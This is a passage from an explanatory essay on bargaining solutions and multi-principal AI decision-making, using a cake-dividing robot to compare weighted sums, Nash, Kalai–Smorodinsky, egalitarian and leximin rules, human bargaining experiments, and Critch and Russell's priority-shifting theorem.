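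For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that the smoothed version gives one Pareto-optimal pair of utilities for every pair of positive weights, and that these utilities change gradually with the weights as long as neither weight gets too close to zero. The disadvantage is that the robot has to work out what its whole policy gives each principal, because it can no longer score each outcome separately and average the scores. The weights also mean something different from those in an ordinary weighted sum, where a weight of 0.8 for Alice would give her the entire cake.

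### Equal weights and unequal scales

Alice and Bob might try to avoid haggling by writing "equal weights" into the contract. Suppose Alice then multiplies all her utilities by three, so that half a cake is worth 60 and a whole one 90. Her preferences haven't changed, but when the robot adds up the utilities, splitting the cake equally comes to 60 + 20 = 80 and giving it all to Alice comes to 90, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

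Tripling Alice's numbers has the same effect as raising her weight from 0.5 to 0.75 on the original scale. Doubling them would have produced a tie. Adding a constant to them all would have made no difference, because every policy's total would have risen by the same amount. Weights of 1/4 for Alice and 3/4 for Bob would undo the tripling and again lead to half each.

Weights therefore mean nothing until the parties have fixed the scales. Greaves makes the same point about Harsanyi's theorem. A sum that represents the overall ranking with one set of scales will generally misrepresent it with another, so the theorem cannot show that everyone counts equally. Greaves accepts this criticism but defends Harsanyi against another, that utilities based on choices between lotteries may not measure how well off people are.

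Peitler and Schlag fix the scales by giving each person's worst option a utility of 0 and best option a utility of 1. Half a cake is then worth 2/3 to both Alice and Bob, and Alice no longer gains by multiplying her utilities by three. But the parties still have to agree on which options count. Suppose the robot could also wreck Alice's kitchen, which is worth −60 to her and 0 to Bob. Her utilities now span 90 points and Bob's span 30, so each of her original points counts for a third as much as one of his. Her effective weight falls to 1/4, and the robot gives Bob the whole cake, even though nobody would propose wrecking the kitchen.

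For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag recommend counting only the options that everyone finds at least as good as no deal. If Alice and Bob would otherwise get nothing, this excludes the wrecked kitchen and restores half each. It also makes the weights depend on the disagreement point, so misestimating what either side would get without a deal affects how much that side's utility counts.

### Efficient policies without weights

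Varying the weights can produce every efficient policy only because lotteries fill the gaps in the feasible set, and some principals will refuse them. Grand-Clément observes that random policies can be hard to explain in fields such as medicine, because they leave part of the decision to a random number generator. Two governments might object even more strongly to leaving a one-time decision to chance.

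Suppose the parties have ruled out lotteries, and the robot learns to cut the cake unevenly, in a way that is worth 22 to Alice and 14 to Bob. This cut is Pareto-optimal, because giving Alice the whole cake would be worse for Bob and the other two divisions would be worse for Alice. But it doesn't maximize the weighted total for any choice of weights. If Alice's weight is *w*₁, the cut's total is 14 + 8*w*₁. This is at least the 20 from an even split only if *w*₁ is at least 0.75, but it is at least the 30*w*₁ from giving Alice the whole cake only if *w*₁ is no more than about 0.64.

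If the parties allowed lotteries, they would not choose the uneven cut. A lottery that gives Alice the whole cake with probability 1/4, and each party half otherwise, is worth (22.5, 15), which is better for both. Refusing lotteries therefore changes which policies are efficient, as well as how the parties can find them.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from rewards. If the system has to follow a deterministic policy, weighted sums can miss some of the Pareto-optimal ones. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that lotteries remove this problem because mixing the deterministic policies that weights can find produces every other efficient combination of utilities.

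Parties who refuse lotteries could instead use a Tchebycheff objective, which minimises the larger of their weighted shortfalls from an ideal. With an ideal of 30 for each and weights of 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob, the larger shortfall is 5.3 for the uneven cut, 6.7 for half each, 10 for the whole cake to Alice and 20 for the whole cake to Bob, so the robot chooses the uneven cut. Qiu and colleagues show that such objectives can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, with or without lotteries, although ties can also lead to policies that are efficient only in the looser sense. Alice and Bob could also name the policy they want, but this soon becomes impractical. A robot that can tell ten colours apart and choose among four divisions has 4¹⁰, or more than a million, deterministic policies.

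### What a contract must state besides weights

A contract with only weights leaves out most of what Alice and Bob have to agree on. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that designers of systems with several objectives have to specify what each party gets if cooperation fails, but usually leave it implicit. The table lists this and the other terms a contract needs, with the entries Alice and Bob would use to reach (25, 10).

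| Term of the contract | Alice and Bob's entry |
|---|---|
| Each principal's utility for every outcome, on a fixed scale | No cake 0, half a cake 20, a whole cake 30, for both |
| The probabilities the system uses | Red and green cakes are equally likely |
| What each principal gets without a deal | Alice 15, Bob 0 |
| The actions the system may take | Whole cake to Alice, half each, whole cake to Bob |
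| The weights, both above zero | 2/3 for Alice, 1/3 for Bob |
| The target, if several policies have the same total | (25, 10) |
| Whether the system may use lotteries, and how it draws them | One even draw between half each and the whole cake to Alice, before the robot sees the cake |
| What happens if the system gains new options | The robot may not use a new way of cutting until both have agreed on its utilities |

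For a robot this simple, the weights are unnecessary because the line about the lottery already specifies the whole policy. Weights become useful when there are too many policies to list. The system can then use the weights to find the policies at the two ends of an edge, and the contract only has to state how to mix those two policies.

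## Choosing a fairness rule

The target in Alice and Bob's contract is (25, 10), but they so far have no argument for preferring it to nearby points on the same edge of the frontier. A bargaining solution would give them one.

Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that people use bargaining solutions either to predict what two negotiators will agree to or to advise them, as an arbitrator would, on what they ought to agree to. Nash had prediction in mind, but Alice and Bob want advice, so a rule that accurately predicts the outcome of hard bargaining could still be the wrong one for them.

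### Four rules

A principal's *gain* is what an agreement is worth to that principal minus what they would get without one. In the earlier case where Alice could build a lesser robot, worth 15 to her, and Bob has no alternative, an agreement worth *a* to Alice and *b* to Bob gives her a gain of *a* − 15 and him a gain of *b*.

The *utilitarian rule* picks the agreement with the largest sum, *a* + *b*. It follows from Harsanyi's impartial planner if a point counts equally no matter who gets it. Half each has a sum of 40, more than any other policy, so the rule picks (20, 20). The calculation doesn't use the disagreement point.

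The *Nash rule* picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, (*a* − 15) × *b*. On the edge between half each and the whole cake for Alice, *b* equals 60 − 2*a*, so the product is 2(*a* − 15)(30 − *a*). The two brackets add up to 15, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Both are therefore 7.5, which gives (22.5, 15). At this point, a small shift in Alice's favour would raise her gain by the same percentage as it would cut Bob's. At half each, where the gains are 5 and 20, giving Alice another half a point would raise her gain by 10% and cut Bob's by only 5%.

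Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed an alternative that Howard Raiffa had described in 1953. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky rule* gives each side the same share of its best possible gain. Alice could gain at most 15 from a deal Bob would accept, and Bob could gain at most 22.5 from a deal Alice would accept. The rule picks the point on the frontier where (*a* − 15)/15 equals *b*/22.5, which is about (23.57, 12.86). Each of them then gets four sevenths of their best possible gain.

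The *egalitarian rule* gives both sides the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. Setting *a* − 15 equal to *b* on the same edge gives (25, 10), so this is the rule that would justify the target in the contract.

| Rule | Agreement (Alice, Bob) | Gains (Alice, Bob) | Chance of the whole cake for Alice, otherwise half each | Needs utilities that are comparable between people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
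| Utilitarian | (20, 20) | 5, 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Nash | (22.5, 15) | 7.5, 15 | 1/4 | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (23.57, 12.86) | 8.57, 12.86 | 5/14 | No |
| Egalitarian | (25, 10) | 10, 10 | 1/2 | Yes |

The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian agreements all have the weights (2/3, 1/3). Two parties could therefore agree on the weights and still differ by 2.5 points on what Alice should get and by 5 points on what Bob should get.

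### The axioms behind the rules

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a fair bargain should meet, which economists call axioms, and proved that only the product meets them all. In Kıbrıs's version there are four:

- The agreement is Pareto-optimal.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same (*symmetry*).
- Changing the scale on which one party's utilities are written does not change the actual agreement (*scale invariance*).
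- If the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, they still choose it when some of the other options disappear (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

The cake example shows how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us measure Alice's gain in units of 7.5 points and Bob's in units of 15. The Nash agreement becomes (1, 1), and the edge it lies on becomes part of the line where the two gains add up to 2. Every deal that both would accept lies in the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the whole triangle were available, the problem would be the same for both parties, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1). Alice and Bob have fewer options than that, but (1, 1) is still one of them, so it remains the answer by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

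Without symmetry, the axioms allow a family of *weighted Nash rules*, which maximize the product of the gains after raising each gain to an exponent that represents that party's bargaining power. If Alice's bargaining power is *p* and Bob's is 1 − *p*, her gain in this example is 15*p* and his is 30(1 − *p*), as long as *p* is at least 1/3. Equal bargaining power gives the ordinary Nash agreement, and *p* = 2/3 gives (25, 10).

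Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*. Under this condition, if new options appear and Alice's best possible gain stays the same, Bob must not end up worse off, and vice versa. The egalitarian rule, which Kalai derived in 1977, satisfies the stronger condition of *strong monotonicity*, under which adding options never hurts anyone. But it isn't scale invariant and can pick a wasteful agreement.

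### Comparing one person's points with another's

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same division of the cake whatever units Alice and Bob use. Under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, the division can change with the units, so anyone using them needs a reason to think that one of Alice's points matters as much as one of Bob's.

Tripling Alice's numbers gives her the whole cake under the utilitarian rule, just as it did with equal weights, but leaves her worse off under the egalitarian rule. Her gain now looks three times as large, so the egalitarian rule equalises 3(*a* − 15) and *b*. This gives (21, 18) on the original scale instead of (25, 10), so Alice loses 4 points.

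Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, point out that there is one way to rescale the utilities so that a single agreement gives both equal gains and the largest total gain, and that the Nash rule picks this agreement. In the cake example, each of Alice's points has to count double. The gains at (22.5, 15) are then 15 each, and no policy has a higher total than 30.

Rules that don't compare utilities between people can't account for how badly each person needs something. If Bob has not eaten for two days and Alice has just had lunch, it seems reasonable to give his utilities more weight. But multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement, because these agreements depend on how Bob ranks lotteries over cake, not on how hungry he is. If two states wanted their agreement to reflect need, they would first have to agree on a common unit, such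 as money or lives saved.

### What a better alternative earns

The rules also differ in how much a party gains from having a good alternative to an agreement. Suppose Alice's alternative is worth *d* instead of 15, and Bob's is still worth nothing.

Under the Nash rule, the product is 2(*a* − *d*)(30 − *a*), which is largest when *a* = (30 + *d*)/2. Alice therefore gains half a point when her outside option improves by one point. Under the egalitarian rule, *a* − *d* = 60 − 2*a*, so *a* = 20 + *d*/3 and she gains a third of a point. The same calculation for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives about 0.27 of a point near *d* = 15. Under the utilitarian rule, she gains nothing. Bob loses two points for every point Alice gains on this edge, so under the Nash rule he loses a full point when her outside option improves by one.

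These rates hold only near the example. When *d* is below 10, the Nash formula would put Alice below 20, the point where the frontier changes slope, so the rule stays at half each. The first 10 points of her outside option therefore add nothing to her result. Near the example, the Nash rule gives her the largest gain for the next point of outside option, but it gives her the smallest total gain when her outside option rises from 0 to 15. She gains 2.5 points under the Nash rule, 3.57 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 5 under the egalitarian rule.

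The totals determine whether a party gains by building an alternative purely for leverage. If building the lesser robot lowered Alice's total by 3 points, she would build it under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, though she would never switch it on. She would not build it under the Nash rule.

### Should a fair rule reward bargaining power?

One argument for rewarding it is practical. If Alice's own robot were worth 22 to her, the plain utilitarian rule would still recommend half each, and she would refuse to sign. Kıbrıs notes that a simple remedy is to let the rule choose only among agreements that both sides prefer to no deal. It would then pick (22, 16).

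This remedy does not settle how much Alice should get above her minimum. If her alternative is worth 15, she gains only 5 points from half each, while Bob gains 20. If she built up that alternative through her own work, she can argue that she gives up something valuable by joining, and that she and Bob should share only what cooperation adds, as they would under the egalitarian rule.

The argument is weaker when the alternative comes from luck, inherited wealth or a threat. Bob's threat to sabotage Alice's robot, for example, would move the disagreement point to (5, −2). If both parties accept that point, the Nash agreement moves from (22.5, 15) to (20, 20) and the egalitarian one from (25, 10) to about (22.33, 15.33). Bob gains at least 5 points under either rule by threatening to do something that would hurt them both. Alice and Bob could prevent this by defining the disagreement point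 in advance as what each would get if neither interfered with the other.

Some rules also give less to a party that is more averse to risk. Kıbrıs describes the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over the candidate's tariff on EU goods, which can be at most 1. If each side's utility rises in proportion to its share of the benefit, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate is more averse to risk, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the Nash rule gives it only 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule 0.38. A cautious negotiator may well accept less to avoid a breakdown, but that seems a poor reason for an impartial arbitrator to give it less.

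Parties who want to honour real alternatives without rewarding investment in leverage can also use what economists call the *deal-me-out* rule, which picks the acceptable agreement closest to equal division. Alice gets 20 if her alternative is worth 20 or less, and exactly the value of her alternative if it is worth more. She therefore has no reason to spend anything on a robot worth 15 that she does not intend to use.

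### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has been the most controversial of Nash's axioms. Nash defended it by arguing that if two people think a bargain is fair, they should be willing to promise not to pursue certain others. That promise leaves them with fewer options, but it doesn't make the original bargain less fair.

Nydegger and Owen show why this is less obvious for two people than for one. A diner who chooses steak over roast beef has no reason to switch to roast beef on hearing that there is also shrimp. But suppose two members of a dining club must order the same dish to get a discount. One prefers steak, then roast beef, then shrimp, and the other has the reverse order. If only steak and roast beef are on offer, they might settle on steak. Once shrimp is available, roast beef becomes the natural compromise, even though neither orders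 the shrimp.

The same question arises if the robot loses the ability to give Bob the whole cake. None of the four rules recommended that division, and the Nash agreement stays at (22.5, 15). But the most Bob can gain falls from 22.5 to 20, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement moves from about (23.57, 12.86) to (24, 12). Defenders of independence would say that Bob has lost nothing he was going to get. The economist William Thomson disagreed. As Nakada and Nakamura (2025) recount in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, he saw no reason why the compromise should not move against Bob if the lost options all favoured Bob.

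A more serious problem with the Nash rule is that adding options can leave one party worse off. Suppose the robot learns a new cut worth 27 to Alice and 13 to Bob. For any level of utility Alice might demand, Bob can now get at least as much as before, and often more. Yet the product of gains is largest at the new cut, so the Nash rule reduces Bob's utility from 15 to 13. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (25, 15), which is better for both than its earlier recommendation. This is a practical advantage for a system that will discover new options after the parties have signed, because Bob would have no reason to stop the robot from learning the cut.

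That protection has limits, since the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on each side's best possible gain. If the new option were an iced cake worth 35 to Alice when she gets all of it, her best possible gain would rise and Bob would get about 12.2 instead of 12.86. Under the egalitarian rule, he would get about 11.4 instead of 10.

Nakada and Nakamura propose weakening the axiom instead of replacing it. Their rules can return a range of agreements when the parties' criteria do not identify a single one. For example, if Alice and Bob agree only that her bargaining power is between 1/2 and 2/3, one such rule returns every agreement from (22.5, 15) to (25, 10), including the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement. Alice and Bob would still need a way to choose within this range, just as parties who back different rules do.

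### A coin toss or a fixed winner

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection to Harsanyi's sum. Suppose the cake can't be cut and neither party has an alternative. Giving it to Alice produces a total of 30, and so does giving it to Bob. Tossing a coin gives each an expected 15, which is also a total of 30, so the utilitarian rule ranks the three policies equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because, unlike a fixed decision for Alice, it gives Bob a fair chance.

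Under the utilitarian rule, Alice and Bob can use the coin to break the tie only when the cake is worth exactly the same to both. If it is worth 31 to Alice and 30 to Bob, the utilitarian rule gives it to her every time. The Nash rule still picks a fair coin. The egalitarian rule picks a coin that favours Bob very slightly, so that both can expect about 15.2.

Harsanyi's defenders reply that a preference for the coin is inconsistent. Once it has landed in Alice's favour, the parties face the same choice as before, between giving her the cake and tossing again. If tossing was better the first time, it should be better now, and they would keep tossing forever. The usual answer is that Bob's position has changed, because he has now had a chance at the cake. A planner who accepts this cares about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself.

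Another reply is to count the fair chance as part of the outcome. If Bob minds losing a coin toss less than he minds being passed over, his utilities should reflect that, and the toss will then give the higher sum. The parties can then keep the utilitarian rule, but they have to list "no cake after a fair draw" and "no cake by decree" as separate outcomes in the contract.

The other three rules need no such repair, because they are based on expected gains and can rank a lottery above either of its outcomes. But they answer Diamond's objection only from the ex ante point of view. Someone who cares about equality ex post will object that the coin toss leaves one person with the cake and the other with nothing, however fair the odds were. Both parties agree on the odds of the toss, and whether a bet is fair when they disagree about the odds is a separate question.

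### Equal gains that waste something

The egalitarian rule can require equal gains even when equality benefits nobody. Suppose neither party has an alternative and Alice, who has a small appetite, can get no more than 10 points from any cake. Bob can get up to 25 from what she leaves. The largest equal gain is 10 each, so the rule picks (10, 10) and the robot has to throw away the rest of Bob's cake. At (10, 25), Bob would get 15 more points and Alice would lose nothing.

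The *leximin* rule fixes this with a small change. It first makes the smaller gain as large as possible, then makes the larger gain as large as possible without reducing the smaller one. Here Alice cannot get more than 10, so the rule maximizes Bob's gain and picks (10, 25). In the main example, it picks the same agreement as the egalitarian rule, because (25, 10) is already efficient.

The repair loses the egalitarian rule's most attractive property, that new options never hurt anyone. Suppose the robot discovers a dessert that is worth 12 to Alice but takes so much of the cake that Bob is also left with 12. Leximin now picks (12, 12), because 12 is a better minimum than 10. Alice gains 2 points and Bob loses 13. Under the plain egalitarian rule, both would have moved up from 10 to 12.

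No rule can avoid this choice altogether. Nydegger and Owen note that a stronger form of monotonicity conflicts with requiring both individual rationality and Pareto optimality. Parties who adopt leximin should expect the better-off side to make large sacrifices for small improvements to the worse-off side. They may also want to limit how much either of them can lose when the system gains a new ability.

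### How people actually bargain

Nydegger and Owen tested the axioms on 30 pairs of male students, who bargained face to face. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide and would get nothing extra if they failed to agree. All ten split it equally. Another ten pairs faced the same task, except that one player could receive no more than 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts that this player would get 37.5 cents and the other 62.5, but all ten pairs again split the dollar equally.

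The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. The unequal values only change the scale of the payoffs, so the Nash rule predicts 30 chips each, or 60 cents and 30 cents. Every pair instead gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so that both earned 40 cents. They were comparing their gains in money, which scale-invariant rules exclude.

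Such a test assumes that each cent is worth the same to a player as the last. In a 1979 experiment described in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), Roth and Malouf removed this assumption. The players bargained over lottery tickets, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. Because each player had only two possible results, the percentage of tickets can serve as that player's utility, whatever the prize is. Any symmetric and scale-invariant rule predicts an equal split of the tickets, whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

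Knowing each other's prizes made a large difference to how players split the tickets. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When each player knew only their own prize, the split was within 3 percentage points of equal on average. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 67% of the tickets on average. That player would have needed 75% to equalise their expected winnings, so the typical deal was a compromise between equal tickets and equal money. These averages come from eight and eleven pairs respectively, but Roth and Malouf found the same pattern in their 1982 experiment, where each chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other.

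Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, suspected that information mattered because it changed what players expected their opponents to accept. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* describe how they tested this. Players with prizes of $40 and $10 first bargained 15 times against a computer, believing it was another person. The computer pushed some players towards an equal split of the tickets and others towards 80% for the player with the smaller prize. The players then bargained with one another, and each could see the other's recent results. Groups with different expectations reached different agreements, although their options and fallbacks were identical.

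*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) is a larger study of how people treat unequal alternatives. It had 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo divide 150 virtual hens, which laid eggs that participants could sell for real money. Each pair had five minutes to chat and exchange offers. The hens' productivity, the taxes and the fallbacks varied across 12 versions of the task. Equal earnings were the most common result, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules predicted the results poorly.

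A better alternative raised a participant's earnings by less than those two rules imply. In five versions, a significant fraction of pairs agreed to equal earnings even though this left one person worse off than no deal. Pairs rarely did so when that person would have given up 62% or more of their fallback. On average, the deal-me-out rule came closest to the agreements people reached. If Alice and Bob were typical participants and thought of cake as these people thought of money, they would probably cut it in half despite Alice's alternative.

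The participants in that study received their fallbacks at random, though. Equal division is less common in experiments where people earn a stronger position through a task. A state that has spent years building its own system may therefore be less willing to accept an equal split than a student who was randomly given the better farm.

The *ultimatum game*, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, provides a different kind of evidence. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can only accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so a player who refuses $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deny the other player $8. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. In a 2003 review of the experiments, the economist Colin Camerer reported that the most common offers were between 40% and 50% of the money, and that players refused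 offers below about 20% roughly half the time.

### Fair but wasteful agreements

The paper that Desai and colleagues submitted to the 2018 NeurIPS conference assumes that the principals will insist on a Pareto-optimal policy. A reviewer doubted that human principals would, because people often seem to prefer a fair agreement that wastes something to an efficient one that is unfair to them. The reviewer held essentially the same view after reading the response to the reviews.

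In most bargaining problems, the parties can have both efficiency and fairness. Bob may well prefer a wasteful (18, 18) to an efficient (30, 0), but he and Alice would both prefer (20, 20) to (18, 18), and it is efficient and just as fair. The objection is strong only when no efficient agreement gives both parties the same amount, as when the options are (10, 10) and (10, 25).

Roth and Malouf tested a case of this kind. One player could have up to a 60% chance of winning $10 instead of $5, and the other up to 30%, with no trade-off between them. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60% and 30%, and one chose 30% each. In another game, an efficient agreement had to give one player at least 50%, while the other could have no more than 40%. Ten of 19 pairs chose 50% and 40%, one chose 40% each, and four failed to agree. Few players wanted to give up value for equality, though they did not know each other's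 prizes and had only $5 at stake.

The refusals in ultimatum games are consistent with this. In those games, the proposer could have offered half but chose to keep more, so refusing punishes an avoidable slight. In Roth and Malouf's first game, nobody could have given the worse-off player any more. People seem to tolerate inequality better when they lose nothing by it and nobody imposed it. This suggests that principals will more readily accept an efficient but unequal policy if they can see that no other policy would have given the worse-off side more.

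Some principals will still object to (10, 25), and their utilities can be adjusted to reflect this. If Alice dislikes seeing Bob get so much more, that outcome may be worth only 6 to her. The choice is then between (10, 10) and (6, 25), which are both Pareto-optimal, and leximin picks (10, 10). But only Alice knows how much the inequality bothers her, and under many rules she could gain by exaggerating it.

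## When the principals expect different things

So far, Alice and Bob have agreed that the cake is equally likely to be red or green. In Critch and Russell's original example, Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but their disagreement changes which policies are Pareto-optimal.

### A bet on the colour

Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, and so does Bob. Splitting the cake equally is worth only 20 to each, so both prefer this policy. When they agreed on the odds, the same policy was worth 15 to each and was wasteful.

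The robot is in effect settling a bet. Critch and Russell compare it to someone holding the money for two people who have bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer won't affect anything else the two do, but the person holding the money needs it to know whom to pay.

A bet can allow a deal that would otherwise fail. Alice's alternative to a deal is worth 22 to her, and Bob's is worth 18 to him. When they agreed on the odds, no policy for the shared robot could match both alternatives. Now that they disagree, each expects much more from the bet than from their alternative. Critch and Russell suggest that negotiators who make such bets explicit might reach more agreements, provided the parties still uphold the contract after one of them has lost.

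The disagreement has to be fairly large before Alice and Bob should stake the whole cake on it. If each is sure of their own colour with probability *p*, the bet is worth 30*p* to each, which exceeds the 20 each gets from half the cake only when *p* is above 2/3. A smaller disagreement can still help them if they want an unequal division. Their earlier contract gave Alice 25 and Bob 10 in expectation, using an even draw between half each and the whole cake for Alice. Suppose Alice is 60% sure of red and Bob is 60% sure of green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and cuts it in half when it is green, she expects 26 and he expects 12, so both prefer this to the draw.

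These gains exist only in the principals' expectations. Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the bet gives one person 30 and the other 0, while half the cake each would have given them 40 in total. The bet may therefore not be fair, even if both would agree to it.

### Why fixed weights cannot produce the bet

Suppose the robot instead looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with a fixed weight *r* for Alice and 1 − *r* for Bob. Once it has seen the colour, it has no uncertainty about the cake. Each of the three divisions has the same utilities whichever colour the cake is, so the robot has no reason to treat the colours differently.

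The thresholds are therefore the same as before. Alice expects 0 if *r* is below 1/3, each expects 20 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Bob expects 0 if it is above 2/3.

At the two thresholds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions and could use the colour to choose between them. When *r* is exactly 1/3, the choice is between half each and the whole cake for Bob, so Alice never gets more than half and cannot expect more than 20. Similarly, Bob cannot expect more than 20 when *r* is exactly 2/3. No fixed weight therefore gives both of them 27, which is how Critch and Russell prove that the usual objective is inadequate here.

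Giving the robot a compromise between their beliefs, such as a 50% chance of each colour, would not help. If the robot planned in advance with equal weights and those odds, it would value the bet at 15 and an even split at 20, so it would reject the bet.

### The theorem and the imaginary coin

Critch and Russell describe each principal's outlook as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of decisions in which the system sees only part of what is going on. Each model contains the possible states of the world, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the principal's utility for every complete sequence of states. The two models must have the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, but everything else can differ.

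The supporting-line argument still works with two priors. A lottery between policies gives each principal the average of their expected utilities from those policies, so the feasible set is still convex. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises *w*₁E₁[U₁] + *w*₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights, where E₁ is the expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ under Bob's. The weights are fixed when the parties sign. With equal weights, the bet has a total of 27.

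Critch introduces an imaginary coin to find out how the system should behave after it has observed something. The coin, which the system never sees, lands on Alice's side with probability *w*₁ and on Bob's side with probability *w*₂. Whichever side it lands on, the world works as that person believes and the system's reward is that person's utility.

A policy's expected reward in this imaginary world is *w*₁E₁[U₁] + *w*₂E₂[U₂], the same total as before. A Pareto-optimal policy for two principals is therefore also optimal for one imaginary owner who does not know how the coin landed, so standard results about a single owner apply to it.

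One of those results, Bellman's principle of optimality, is that a best plan must also be the best way to continue from any point that the plan might reach. Another is Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. After a history *h*, the probability that the coin landed on Alice's side is proportional to *w*₁P₁(*h*), where P₁(*h*) is the probability that Alice's model gave to the observations in *h*. For Bob's side, it is proportional to *w*₂P₂(*h*). The system should therefore choose the action that maximises

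*w*₁P₁(*h*) × E₁[U₁ | *h*, action] + *w*₂P₂(*h*) × E₂[U₂ | *h*, action].

This is the main result of both 2017 papers. The system evaluates each principal's prospects using that principal's own beliefs. It also multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that the principal gave to what the system has seen, which is called *priority shifting*. The probabilities P₁(*h*) and P₂(*h*) take the system's own actions as given, so predicting what the system would choose to do doesn't increase a principal's weight. As with fixed weights, both starting weights should be positive to guarantee Pareto optimality in the strict sense.

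If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The ratio is now nine to one, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake because this is above two to one. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets the whole cake. The next table gives the best policy for other starting weights.

| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
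|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | Whole cake to Bob | Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/19 and 2/11 | Half each | Whole cake to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| Between 2/11 and 9/11 | Whole cake to Alice | Whole cake to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Between 9/11 and 18/19 | Whole cake to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | Whole cake to Alice | Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The bet is the best policy for weights from about 0.18 to 0.82, so Alice and Bob have less reason to haggle over the exact weights when they disagree this strongly.

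### When the weights stay fixed

If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁(*h*) and P₂(*h*) are always equal. Dividing both terms by that shared value doesn't change which action is best, so the weights stay at their starting values. Harsanyi's weighted sum is therefore a special case of Critch and Russell's theorem.

Economists have a similar result about betting. Classical theory predicts that when people share a fixed total and evaluate risks by expected utility, no efficient division involves a bet (Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026). This prediction depends on common beliefs and some aversion to risk. Boonen and Ghossoub study a different departure from the classical case, in which one participant distorts probabilities when evaluating a gamble.

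Disagreement can also matter without shifting the weights. Suppose a cake is in one of two sealed boxes, and the robot has to hand out the boxes before anyone opens them. Alice is 90% sure the cake is in the left box, and Bob is 90% sure it is in the right one. If Alice gets the left box and Bob the right, each expects a utility of 27. If they get the opposite boxes, each expects 3. The robot has observed nothing, so the weights are unchanged, but it still has to judge each person's prospects by that person's beliefs. A robot that averaged their beliefs would rate the two arrangements equally.

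The theorem applies to disagreements that remain after discussion. Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows the other's prior and has already taken it into account. If Alice learned that Bob had looked through the bakery window, she would probably adopt his view of the colour, and they would have nothing to bet on. The model does not cover principals who are still learning from each other's opinions while they negotiate.

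### Wanting to know who is right

A shared system may have reason to look for evidence that neither principal would want if it served them alone. If the robot served only Alice, she would not give up anything to learn the cake's colour. With two principals and equal weights, knowing the colour raises what each expects from 20 to 27, so each would give up as much as 7 points for the robot to check the colour before it divides the cake. A system shared by two states might therefore use resources to test their rival forecasts even if the answers have no other use.

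Critch also proposes a more speculative reading of the imaginary coin, in which it connects a claim about how the world works with a claim about what the system ought to value. Evidence for one principal's view of the facts then also counts as evidence for that principal's goals. Philosophers usually treat this as a confusion, and Critch calls the reading somewhat unnatural. But some people feel that observing the world can lead them to the right answer to a moral question, and Critch suggests that a person whose mind is a compromise between several outlooks might experience priority shifting this way. The theorem does not depend on this suggestion, and it is not evidence that human moral thinking works like that.

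### How quickly the weights shift

Suppose the robot now divides a cake every week and the principals' utilities add up over time. Each cake has a 70% chance of being red, independent of the others. Alice believes this, while Bob believes the chance is 50%. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each green cake multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Logarithms turn these multiplications into sums. The logarithm of the ratio grows on average by 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or about 0.082 per cake. With equal starting weights and growth at this rate, the logarithm reaches about 4.1 after 50 cakes, which is a ratio of about 61 to 1. The ratio reaches 2 after about nine cakes, and the robot then stops cutting the cake in half and gives Alice all of it.

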